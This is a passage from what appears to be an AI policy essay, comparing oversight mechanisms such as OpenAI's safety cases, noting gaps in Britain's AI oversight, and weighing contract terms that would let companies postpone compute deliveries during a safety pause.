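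| Safety cases at OpenAI | Yes, while OpenAI keeps the rule | Yes, while OpenAI keeps the rule | No |
| White House Accord | Not directly | Only through a board committee that has the power | No |

Britain has not filled the gap either. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed several things missing from the country's approach to AI, including independent verification of safety claims, controls on training and the power to stop. The AI Security Institute, which tests AI for the government, had already said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

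The executives who sign the contracts and the directors who approve them still control spending on capacity. They could link that spending to safety by negotiating a right to postpone deliveries if a pause lasted more than, say, three months. Suppliers would charge for that right because they have to order turbines and chips years ahead. A company that expected only short pauses would probably not think it worth the price.
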